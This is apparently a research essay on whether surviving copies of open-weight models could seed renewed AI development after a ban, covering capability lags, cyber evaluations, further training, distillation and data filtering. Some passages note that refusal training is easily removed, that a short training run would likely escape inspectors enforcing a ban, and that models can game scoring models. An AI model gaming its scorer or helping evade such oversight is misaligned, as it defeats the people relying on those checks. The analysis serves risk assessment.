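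These collections are useful evidence that some copies will survive together with working software. They probably consist mostly of small models, because their owners want something that runs on a laptop. Someone trying to build a more powerful AI would prefer a large model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, but the only working copy they find might be a 27-billion-parameter model on a hobbyist's USB stick.

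### What the weights leave out

A model that runs is still missing much of what its developer used to make it. Developers choose and filter the training text, decide what order to use it in, write the training code and adjust many settings along the way. Without the text, the code and a record of these choices, outsiders can improve the model but can't repeat its training.

Most developers withhold at least part of it. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the information about training data requested by the Open Source Initiative, the body that defines open-source software. The European Open Source AI Index calls weights the "most inscrutable component" of a model and says very little of Llama is open apart from its weights.

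Much of a recent model's ability can come from training material its users never see. Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro by training the older Kimi K3 further with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training program strengthens whatever earned a good score. According to 问舟, this training covered hundreds of fields. Someone with the weights has the result, but to repeat the process on another model they would have to create the tasks and scoring methods again.

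Fully open releases fill part of the gap. Lambert's examples include OLMo 2 and Olmo 3, from the American institute Ai2, and Olmo 3 includes a version trained to reason. Ai2's Tülu 3 adds an open method for turning a base model into a chatbot. Switzerland's Apertus, which has 70 billion parameters, is fully open too. Records of failures can also help someone starting again. When Meta released its OPT model in 2022, it published the engineers' logbook, which records the crashes and restarts during training.

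These models are much smaller than Kimi or Ergo, so the copies with the best instructions are different from the most capable copies. A well-prepared group would want both kinds, so that it could run the strongest model and use a fully open release as a guide to training another. Developers also describe many of their methods in research papers, which take up almost no storage space. A skilled team could probably work out much of what OLMo's instructions don't cover, particularly with a capable model to help.

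The training data takes up much more storage than the model. At roughly four bytes per token, the 15.6 trillion tokens used to train Llama 3.1 405B would fill about 62 terabytes, or 77 times as much as its 16-bit weights. Far fewer people will have saved the data than the weights, even where the developer published it. A group that could still reach large archives of web pages and books could replace the data, though the work would be tedious. Finding enough computing power to train a large new model on it would be harder.

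## Measuring what an open model can do as it stands

People usually describe an open-weight model's ability by how far it trails the best closed models. Estimates made in 2026 range from two to ten months, depending on the tests, the models and how the lag is measured. Someone judging a surviving copy would learn more from which tasks open models do well or badly than from the overall lag.

### Counting the lag

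Raschka calculated lags with the Progress Index, a measure from the testing company Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on one scale. For each open-weight model, the lag is the time from the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as high to the day the open model's weights became public.

Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 337 on this index. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November 2026. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had appeared. The leading closed model by then, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

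Open models' lag behind closed models on release day has varied without a steady trend. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 130, Kimi K3 95 and Amazon's Ergo 175. These figures only measure past lags. Kimi K3 matched a closed model from three months earlier, but that doesn't mean an open model will match today's best closed model three months from now.

Other measures use different tests. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a general index and about fifteen into a cybersecurity index. Most of those fifteen test whether a model can build exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw). Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses the cybersecurity index to compare open and closed models. Hugging Face's autumn report, which 凤凰网 summarised, took its estimate of the lag from a composite leaderboard called AI World. Mozilla fitted trend lines to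 data from METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of the tasks AI models can complete.

| Measure | Open-weight models compared | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Index | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 3 December 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |
| AI World leaderboard | Leading models, autumn 2026 | 2 to 5 months | 凤凰网 |
| General index | Average, January to May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Task length | Trend, September 2026 | 4.4 months | Mozilla |
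| Cybersecurity index | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Barry |

The public can use nearly all the models in these comparisons. One exception is Claude Mythos Preview, which Epoch AI included in its cybersecurity index although Anthropic offered it only to selected partners. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so open models are probably further behind the best existing AI than these figures show.

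Open models are not always weaker at cybersecurity than at other things, although the table may give that impression. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that GLM-5.2 was similar overall to a closed model released six months earlier, and similar on cybersecurity to one released only four months earlier. The choice of tests and the date of the comparison seem to affect the measured gap at least as much as the subject does. Closed models improved sharply at hacking in April 2026, so any later comparison was against much stronger closed models.

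Small differences between the measures mean little. Epoch AI gave Kimi K2.6, one of the leading open-weight models of spring 2026, a score of 151.6 on its general index, with an uncertainty range of 148.4 to 159.3. That range is wider than the average gap of 8 points between open and closed models. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open models were three months behind on average, with a gap of 7 points, so there is no clear sign that they have fallen further behind.

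The gap also changes with every big release. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index when Moonshot announced it in October (Franzen, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, 2026). Six weeks later it was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models on the same index (EconoTimes, *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level*, 2026), because Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 in the meantime.

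### How long a task an open model can finish

METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has models attempt the same tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* fits a curve for each model that relates the time a person needs for a task to the model's chance of success. The point where the curve crosses 50% is the model's time horizon. A model with a horizon of 12 hours completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person 12 hours, though it may spend much less time on them.

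Few of METR's published results are for open-weight models. In an early comparison, METR found that DeepSeek's models from mid-2025 could work on their own about as well as the best closed models from late 2024. METR later revised its tasks, and a forum post by louismegatron noted that results on the new set did not yet include any Chinese model.

Mozilla's estimate therefore probably depends on a small number of open models, and Mozilla itself calls the calculation a simplified reproduction. It found that the time horizon of closed models doubled every 5.5 months. Over a lag of 4.4 months, the horizon would grow by a factor of

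2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) ≈ 1.74

An open model would then manage tasks a little over half as long as those the best closed model of the same date could manage. Claude Opus 4.6, the closed model in Mozilla's example, had a horizon of about 12 hours, so an open model from the same time would have had one of about 7 hours.

METR has since tested public models on harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that horizons were doubling every 3.6 months and that the best had reached 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. At that rate, an open model 4.4 months behind would have a horizon of about 12 hours. The estimate is 15 hours with Raschka's lag of 93 days, and 8 hours with a lag of six and a half months. These figures are extrapolated, not measured, but they suggest that the best open-weight models can complete about half of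 the software tasks that take a skilled person one or two working days.

Mozilla also found that the horizons of open models were doubling every 3.9 months, faster than those of closed models. If both trends continued, open models would overtake closed ones in less than a year. That seems unlikely, because METR's newer results give a faster rate for closed models, which removes the open models' apparent advantage.

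### Coding tests, public and private

A model's score on a coding test depends partly on the agent software that lets the model read files, run programs and try again. Developers often test their own models with software that suits those models. DeepSWE, a software engineering test, avoids this by using the same agent software for every model.

According to 凤凰网, the open models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 each solved 69% of the tasks, compared with 70% for Claude Fable 5 and 74% for the leading model. GLM-5.3 cost $3.99 per task on average, against $13.41 for Fable 5. Someone with a copy of GLM-5.3 would lose very little on this kind of work by not having a closed model.

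Private tests can give a very different result. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights, ran the model on its own servers and compared it with closed models on several tests. One was PortBench, an unpublished test that CAISI developed, in which a model has to rewrite a program in a different programming language.

| Test | Available to developers | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
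| GPQA Diamond, science questions | Yes | 91.4% | 90.9% | 95.5% |
| SWE-Bench Verified, fixing software faults | Yes | 75.3% | 87.1% | 81.0% |
| PortBench, rewriting programs | No | 41.7% | 60.7% | 78.0% |

GLM-5.2 was less than 6 percentage points behind GPT-5.5 on the public coding test but 36 points behind on the private one. Z.ai had said the model's coding ability was roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found the model significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

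Developers of open models may train on public tests, or on very similar tasks, which would make the scores overstate what the models can do with unfamiliar work. PortBench may also just be harder. When every good model gets most of a test right, the scores bunch together near the top even if the models differ a lot. The figures in the table fit either explanation.

Jack Clark wrote in *Import AI 465* (2026) that open-weight models can be "superficially quite strong" but sometimes don't generalise as well as closed ones. His company, Anthropic, sells closed models. Mozilla has the opposite interest, since it advocates for open models (Tom's Hardware, *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*).

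Epoch AI's trial of six models on its own work supports Clark. Each model had one attempt at each of 11 realistic tasks, such as building data tools and drafting short reports, with no human help. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that no model reliably met Epoch's standards. The closed models did best on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis, while the open-weight models struggled even with that. Eleven tasks are too few to measure the size of the difference.

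But a larger private test, AA-Briefcase, suggests the opposite. Its office tasks require a model to work through thousands of files and produce spreadsheets, presentations and other documents. Nobody outside the testing company has seen the tasks. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 met 51% of the requirements, compared with 56% for Claude Fable 5 and 41.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. If open models were good only at tests their developers had seen, Kimi K3 should not have beaten Sol. It was slow, however, taking nearly an hour per task.

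Moonshot's own results for Kimi K3 were more mixed. The model beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published with it, and Fable 5 on 12 (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). Developers choose which benchmarks to publish, so independent tests are better evidence.

The best open models now seem close to closed ones on well-defined coding and office work, but they have more trouble with some long or specialised tasks. In a test of finding several facts in a million-token text, DeepSeek V4-Pro retrieved 41% of them and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 89%, according to Mozilla. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific work, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 13% and GPT-6 Astra 63%, according to 凤凰网. Most of the open models tested scored below 10%. An index that averages many tests could easily hide a gap that large.

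### Serious harm in human hands

How far an open model lags behind the best model is a poor guide to misuse. A criminal only needs a model good enough for a particular crime, so the risk depends on what a copy can do.

The best evidence is on hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two open-weight models on 70 short cybersecurity tasks and on longer attacks against simulated networks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that on the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier, and on a long attack it matched one from nearly seven months earlier. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025.

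In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the two institutes tested Kimi K3 on a simulated 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, Kimi K3 reached step 17 and the strongest American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven of theirs.

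The difference was greatest on the hardest tasks. In a test of 41 software flaws, the strongest closed models achieved the most serious kind of exploit for an average of 20, while Kimi K3 achieved it for none.

UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 can attack a small, weakly defended network on its own if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. Real networks are often harder targets than the simulated one, which had no defenders responding to the attack and no penalty for setting off alarms.

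These results probably understate what the best open-weight model can do now. Moonshot AI reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing the weights, but the model still scored 81% on a hacking test, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, October 2026). It would have scored 90.5% without the reduction. Kimi K3, from three months earlier, scored 33%, so the company removed far less ability than it had added.

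A surviving copy would also lack most of the protections around a closed model. The only one left would be its training to refuse dangerous requests, which AISI says people with the weights can often reverse easily. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but never refused when asked to develop exploits as an agent.

Evidence on biological weapons is more limited. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models it tested. But CAISI didn't check whether the answers were correct, so the result is better evidence of the model's willingness to answer than of how much it would help somebody.

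A copy's hacking ability should become less dangerous over time if defenders keep working. AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare. Under a ban that froze AI development, defenders could keep fixing software while the attackers' copies stayed the same. Help with biology would probably stay dangerous for longer, because new vaccines take much longer to develop and distribute than software updates.

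### Help with AI research

Much of the work of building a more capable model is programming, such as writing training code, finding mistakes and running experiments. The DeepSWE results suggest that the best open models could do a good deal of this programming, and almost as well as closed models.

Deciding what to try is much harder for any current model. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The closed models in Epoch's trial also did poorly at designing informative experiments and interpreting the results. Open models are unlikely to be better, so a group using a surviving copy would still need people who could decide what to try and recognise a bad result.

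Time horizons may also overstate how much real research a model can do. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons estimated from benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about work inside their companies. For tasks on which the models succeed 80% of the time, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The two kinds of figure don't measure quite the same thing, and Naam was arguing against forecasts of very rapid progress. Still, differences in definition alone can't explain a ratio of 33. The horizon of 8 to 15 hours estimated above for open models applies to tidy tasks with checkable answers, and could be well under an hour for a researcher's ordinary work.

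Even so, someone who can split a project into small tasks and check each result could get a lot of research help from a model that would fail at the whole project on its own.

### The best model before the cut-off

A copy's weights stay as they were when the developer released the model. If development stops, the best possible seed is the best surviving model published before the cut-off.

The exact date could make a large difference, because progress is uneven. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis from the research company SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue against using one set of benchmarks for the whole history of language models. People design a benchmark to separate the models of their own time, and it stops being informative once developers have improved their models so much that nearly all of them do well on it. The researchers therefore divide the history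 into three eras, for early scaling, reasoning and agents, and test the models of each era on that era's benchmarks.

In each era, a closed company made an advance and moved ahead. Other developers then worked out what it had done and caught up, each time taking about half as long as before. Three eras are not many for a trend, and choosing benchmarks to fit each era involves judgement. But the gap on the Intelligence Index has opened and closed in a way that fits this cycle.

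If a cut-off came soon after such an advance, no open copy would include it. If nobody had published weights after June 2026, the strongest open-weight model for hacking would have been GLM-5.2, which matched closed models from before the big improvement in April. One month later, people could download Kimi K3, which got six steps further in the simulated attack and was the first open model to finish it.

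If a ban covered only the publication of weights, closed models would keep improving and the lag would keep growing. But if all development stopped, a seed from early December 2026 would stay roughly level with Claude Fable 5.1 on general tests until somebody improved it.

Finding the right copy may matter more than the difference between open and closed models. On Epoch's general index, the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 142 and Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, scored about 152. That gap of about 10 points is larger than the average gap of 8 between open and closed models. R1, the most downloaded of the very large models, is one of the most likely to turn up on an old disk, while Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights had been public for only a month by early December. The survivors might well find a copy of R1 first and have to decide whether to start with it or keep looking.

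## Estimating what further training could add

People who found DeepSeek-R1 on an old disk could train it further. Further training can raise some of a model's scores by tens of percentage points, occasionally for less than $100. The gains can be this cheap because the model has often already learned most of what it needs. Adding abilities or knowledge that a model lacks is harder, and a group trying to build a more powerful AI would probably have to do that too.

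### Four ways to train a finished model

The simplest method is fine-tuning on examples, usually questions paired with good answers. A thousand examples can be enough, but somebody has to write or find them.

Reinforcement learning needs tasks and a way to score the results, but no worked solutions. Maths problems with known answers and programming tasks with automatic tests suit this method. The model has to attempt each task several times, which takes a lot of computing power.

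Continued pretraining extends the model's original training with additional ordinary text. It is the most direct way to add knowledge of a new subject or recent events, but a big change can take trillions of tokens.

In distillation, another model, called the teacher, generates the training examples. A teacher can generate hundreds of thousands of answers, far more than most groups of people could write. After a ban or a collapse, though, the best teachers might be unavailable.

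Developers often combine these methods. DeepSeek's paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training the company's V3 base model on thousands of examples, then by reinforcement learning, then on more examples, and finally by reinforcement learning again.

### What a training run costs

For training on a fixed set of text, the amount of computation is roughly

operations = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

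In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. They then tried to teach some of the models a subject they had removed from that text, using up to 300 million more tokens. By the formula, training each base model took about 2.3 × 10^22 operations, about 1,800 times the 1.2 × 10^19 used in the longest run of further training.

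Continued pretraining can take about as much computation as the original training. According to *Kimi K2* (2025), Moonshot AI trained K2, which has 32 billion active parameters, on 15.5 trillion tokens. That comes to about 3 × 10^24 operations. To make K2's successor, *Kimi-K2.5*, the company trained K2's base model on about 15 trillion more tokens of text and images, according to the successor's download page. This nearly doubled the total.

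R1's training was between these extremes. DeepSeek used 512 of Nvidia's H800 chips for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero, an experimental first version, and for about 80 hours to train R1. Making the training data took another 5,000 chip-hours, which brings the total to about 147,000. An H800 can perform at most about 10^15 operations per second at 16-bit precision. If the chips averaged a third of that, the project took about 1.8 × 10^23 operations, or 6% of the computation used to train K2's base model. The DeepSeek and K2 base models have similar numbers of active parameters.

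The table uses the same assumption about speed to show how long each run would keep a server with eight H800s busy.

| Further training | Operations | Share of base model's training | Time on one server |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Deep Ignorance*, longest run | 1.2 × 10^19 | 0.05% | 1.3 hours |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.8 × 10^23 | about 6% (compared with Kimi K2) | 2.1 years |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2.9 × 10^24 | 97% | 34 years |

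In practice, one server couldn't train the larger models, because training needs much more memory than running. Common training methods use about 16 bytes per weight, since the program also has to store the correction to each weight and a record of recent corrections. For R1's 671 billion weights, that is nearly 11 terabytes, or the memory of 17 such servers. A model with 32 billion weights would barely fit on one. People whose hardware has less memory can train an adapter instead of the whole model.

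Inspectors enforcing a ban would have little chance of noticing a training run that finishes on one server in an afternoon. Repeating K2.5's training would be much harder to hide, because it would take more than six months even with 512 chips.

### Large gains from a little training

R1-Zero is the best-known case of a large gain from further training. DeepSeek tested the model on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for secondary-school students. The model's average score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over the course of reinforcement learning.

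In each of 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, or about 5.3 million attempts in all. A program scored each attempt only on whether the final answer was correct and the format was right. As training went on, the model's answers grew longer and included more checking and more changes of approach, although DeepSeek had given it no examples of this. Its answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, so DeepSeek added the other stages to make R1.

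DeepSeek improved R1 considerably within a few months. In scores published by NIST, the May 2025 version fixed 44.6% of the software faults in SWE-Bench Verified, compared with 25.4% for the original. Its score on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, rose from 16.7% to 35.5%. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, it gained only 1.5 points. DeepSeek seems to have used much the same base model for both versions, so most of the improvement probably came from further training.

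A much smaller project also produced a large gain. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba, on 1,000 questions with worked solutions. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, or about seven chip-hours, roughly 1/21,000 of what R1 needed.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 26.7% | 50.0% |
| MATH500, competition problems | 84.0% | 92.6% |
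| GPQA Diamond, science questions | 49.0% | 56.6% |

On AIME, the model went from solving 8 of 30 problems to solving 15. With so few problems, the exact size of that gain means little, but the model also improved on the other two tests, which have hundreds of questions. It did better still when the researchers made it think for longer, which doesn't change the weights.

The choice of examples mattered a lot. The researchers began with 59,029 questions, removed low-quality ones and any that either of two Qwen models could already solve, then chose 1,000 of the rest to cover 50 subjects. Models trained on 1,000 examples chosen in simpler ways, such as at random, did about 30% worse on the AIME. Training on all 59,000 was not much better than training on the chosen 1,000.

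Google's Gemini wrote the worked solutions, and only 53.6% of them were correct. A model could hardly have learned much new mathematics from a thousand solutions, nearly half of them wrong. It seems more likely that it learned to work through problems at length, using mathematics it already knew. If so, the same examples would help a weaker base model much less.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

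A model that solves more problems after training may have learned to do something new, or it may just succeed more often at things it could already do occasionally. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tried to tell these apart by giving models many attempts at each problem and counting it as solved if any attempt was right.

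Models trained by reinforcement learning beat their base models when each had one attempt at a problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when each had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one maths test, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version did. To rule out lucky guesses, the researchers read the base model's reasoning on 25 simple maths problems that it solved less than 5% of the time, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them.

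Yue and colleagues concluded that the training had made existing solutions more likely and had lost some of the rare ones. Distillation, however, added ways of solving problems that the base model had lacked.

The arithmetic of R1's training method shows how this limit can arise. The program compares each attempt with the others in its group:

advantage = (score − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

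Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If 4 of 16 attempts are right, each right attempt gets an advantage of +1.7 and each wrong one gets −0.6. If all 16 are wrong, every score equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the program can't learn anything from the problem.

If a model has a probability p of solving a problem in one attempt, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^16. That is 97% for a problem the model solves one time in five, but only 0.16% for one it solves once in 10,000 attempts, so the model would almost never learn from the harder problem during the training.

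Later studies found several exceptions. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) reproduced the crossover on the AIME for a model with 7 billion parameters, where the base model matched the trained model at 64 attempts. With 32 billion parameters, the trained model stayed ahead at every number of attempts tested. On a type of logic puzzle that is probably rarer in ordinary training text, the training expanded the range of problems that models of both sizes could solve.

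*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports a more dramatic case. A small Qwen model failed every problem in one family of puzzles, even with 128 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning in stages, it solved all 100 test puzzles. The training seems to have added an ability rather than drawn out one the model already had, though the test puzzles were of the same kind as the training puzzles.

Task difficulty seems to explain much of the disagreement. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports experiments that controlled everything the models had learned beforehand. Reinforcement learning added abilities when the tasks were slightly harder than those in the original training, with gains of up to 42% at 128 attempts, but not when the tasks were already familiar or much too hard. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*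 (2026), a survey, describes the current debate similarly.

Training may also add more when a model uses tools, because the model can learn to combine steps. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, used reinforcement learning to train a small Qwen model to answer questions that required two searches, the second depending on the result of the first. Given 64 attempts at each of 100 questions, the original model answered 77 and the trained model 81. The trained model solved five questions that the original did not and failed one that the original solved, which is too small a difference to be confident of a real gain. The gain over fine-tuning is clearer, since a copy fine-tuned on expert examples of the same training questions answered 73. The model trained by reinforcement learning solved nine questions that this copy did not, and the copy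 solved one that the other model did not.

*KARL* (2026) reports a larger effect from training GLM 4.5 Air, an open-weight model, to search for information. After three rounds of training, the model did better with two attempts than the original did with 16. The original might still catch up if given hundreds of attempts, as Yue's base models did, but it would have a large gap to close.

The starting version of the model may also matter. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning on a base model improved its results with one attempt and with 32. Reinforcement learning on a model already fine-tuned on examples improved its results with one attempt but worsened them with 32. This doesn't settle the question, because Yue's crossovers often came later than 32 attempts, but it is a reason to keep a copy of the base model as well as the chatbot version.

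A little outside help can teach a model to solve problems it never solves on its own. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, identified problems at the edge of a model's ability and gave it worked solutions to 20 of them before each round of reinforcement learning. They tested five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. After three rounds, the share of problems the models could solve within 256 attempts rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it fell by 0.5 points. A teacher model wrote the solutions, but three rounds need only about 60, so experts could write them by hand.

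Even if further training only made a model more reliable, the model could do much better on long tasks. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time has a 0.6% chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake. At 99%, the chance is 37%. A group using an old copy for research might therefore get a much more useful assistant without teaching it anything new. For problems that no surviving model can solve even occasionally, the group would need worked solutions from people or a series of easier tasks leading up to those problems.

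### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120B in August 2025, its researchers tried to find out how dangerous other people could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined a skilled group that had millions of dollars to spend on computing but could not build such a model from scratch. They trained one version of gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and another in hacking, mainly by reinforcement learning with OpenAI's own software, and compared both with o3, a closed OpenAI model.

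The biology version improved on many tests, mostly because it no longer refused to answer and because it used a web browser. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four internal tests and did worse on the other three. On a set of outside tests, it was about level with o3 and 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek-R1 with a browser.

The hacking version hardly improved. Its score on professional-level exercises rose by less than the margin of error. Without hints, neither it nor o3 completed any of the longer attacks on simulated networks. The researchers also fine-tuned gpt-oss on successful examples from a stronger model and tried other ways to improve its performance, but none of these added more than four points.

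OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that even the specially trained versions fell short of the company's "High" risk level in both subjects, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The company wanted to release the model, so it had an interest in that result. But its training methods were also better than almost any outside group's, which makes the small gain in hacking more convincing.

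The result may not apply to much larger efforts. Wallace and colleagues say that their training sets were fairly small and their agent software simple, and that further pretraining might have added more. They had only 264 hacking exercises to train on. Most of the failures they saw came from poor time management, trouble with tools and giving up too soon, which have little to do with hacking. Broad training on long tasks could plausibly reduce all of these.

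Kimi K3.1 Pro is evidence that further training can add to a model's abilities. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a version Moonshot trained from Kimi K3 without removing any hacking material scored 57 points higher than K3 on the company's own hacking test.

The same training had much less effect on some other abilities. The score on an internal test of long programming tasks rose only from 55.95% to 61.2%, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. Moonshot hasn't published the cost of the training, so we can't tell whether a group without a large company's resources could have achieved either gain.

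Neither company's figures cover AI research, the ability that matters most in a seed. OpenAI left it out of the gpt-oss study because it judged the model far from dangerous in that area and thought a little more fine-tuning was unlikely to change that. That judgement was reasonable for a model from 2025, but it may not hold for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

### Knowledge that the developer left out

A developer can try to make a model less dangerous by removing a subject from its training text. O'Brien and colleagues did this with biological knowledge that might help someone make a weapon. Their stricter filter removed 8% to 10% of the documents. The filtered models did badly on questions about the missing subject but about as well as an unfiltered model on everything else. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation required.

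The researchers then trained the filtered models on 300 million tokens of text about the missing subject, and the models still lagged behind the unfiltered one. This made the filter more than ten times as resistant as earlier protections that developers add after the main training. But that much training would take 1.3 hours on a single server, and the experiment doesn't show how much someone could gain by training for weeks.

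The filtering also didn't stop the models from using the missing knowledge when the researchers supplied it, for example in search results. People working with an old copy of a model could do the same with harmless material. They could give it papers on useful advances in AI research made since it was trained, and might not need to retrain it.

Filtering out only part of the training text on a subject seems to do little to limit what a model learns about it. For gpt-oss, OpenAI removed about half of the text in several biology collections. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability that had no such cut, and found no clear difference in biology. A model can apparently learn a fact from the copies that remain.

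Moonshot AI's filtering of the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro also had a limited effect. During training, the model's ability to exploit software flaws kept rising. Moonshot traced this to security material in the general training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. It removed both but kept ordinary programming. This lowered the model's score on the hacking test only from 90.5% to 81%, undoing about a sixth of its improvement over K3. DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1 Flash scored 85.7% on the same test, according to Constantin.

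This probably worked less well than the biology filter for two reasons. First, Moonshot began filtering after K3's original training, when the model had presumably already been trained on a great deal of material about security. Second, finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill as fixing one, so a developer can't remove that skill without making the model worse at programming. The same would probably be true of AI research, which depends on programming and mathematics. Developers would therefore find it very hard to filter out the abilities that would let someone use a published model as a seed.

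### Using an old model to train a new one

People could use an old copy to help build a new model instead of improving the copy itself. The copy could write training examples and much of the code, and check the results. Companies already do part of this with open-weight models. Fortune (2026) reports that Thinking Machines, an American company, used Kimi K2.5 to write early training data for its Inkling model.

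A student usually ends up somewhat worse than its teacher. On the 2024 AIME, the model that Muennighoff and colleagues trained on Gemini's solutions scored 56.7% at its best, compared with 60% for Gemini. DeepSeek used 800,000 examples to distill R1 into a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, which scored 72.6%, compared with 79.8% for R1. These are impressive results for much smaller models, but this kind of copying won't produce a model more capable than the best surviving teacher.

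To train a student model that outperforms its teacher, people have to select from the teacher's outputs. Suppose an old model solves a type of problem 10% of the time. If it makes 50 attempts at each problem, it will get at least one right answer on 99.5% of the problems. A program that can recognise correct answers could keep only those, and a student trained on them might solve such problems much more reliably than the teacher. DeepSeek used this kind of selection in the third stage of R1's training.

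A group with one base model and enough computing power could also train its own teacher models for distillation, without access to a stronger model from somebody else. According to published research notes on Kimi K3, Moonshot used reinforcement learning to train nine specialist versions, covering different subjects and amounts of effort, then distilled them into a single model.

A student model may also fail to learn whatever its teacher refuses to write. The Decoder suggests this is one reason Kimi K3 did well on general tests but was far behind the best American models on government hacking tests. If Moonshot had trained K3 on Claude's answers, those answers would have contained few advanced attacks, because Anthropic blocks such requests. This explanation is plausible, but the gap may not have lasted long. K3.1 Pro scored much higher on Moonshot's own test, which suggests that a developer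 can train a missing ability directly if it has tasks that can be checked automatically.

Computing power is a more serious limit for a group training a model from scratch. Training a new base model like Kimi K2 would take about 3 × 10^24 operations. Having an old model of the same size write all the training text would add a third to that. On 100 servers with eight H800s each, the training would take about four months and the writing at least six weeks. The resulting model would be roughly as good as K2, unless the group had also found better methods or data. Most groups would do better to use that computing power to keep training the best copy they had.

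It is unclear whether repeated rounds of improvement could continue for long. The experiments by Cai and colleagues and the work on GLM 4.5 Air both stopped after three rounds, with the models still better than when they started. But later rounds need harder tasks, and someone has to supply those tasks and a way to check the answers.

A model's answers are easiest to check in mathematics and programming. For work without a clear right answer, developers often use a second model to score the attempts, and the model in training can learn to get high scores without doing better work. DeepSeek avoided such scorers for R1's reasoning tasks for this reason. It used them for general questions, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final training stage. Choosing which experiment to run next is also hard to score, because it may take weeks of computing to find out whether the choice was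 good. A group rebuilding AI from an old copy could probably train the copy to be a much better programmer well before they could train it to direct the research.

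## Estimating what agent software and longer computation could add

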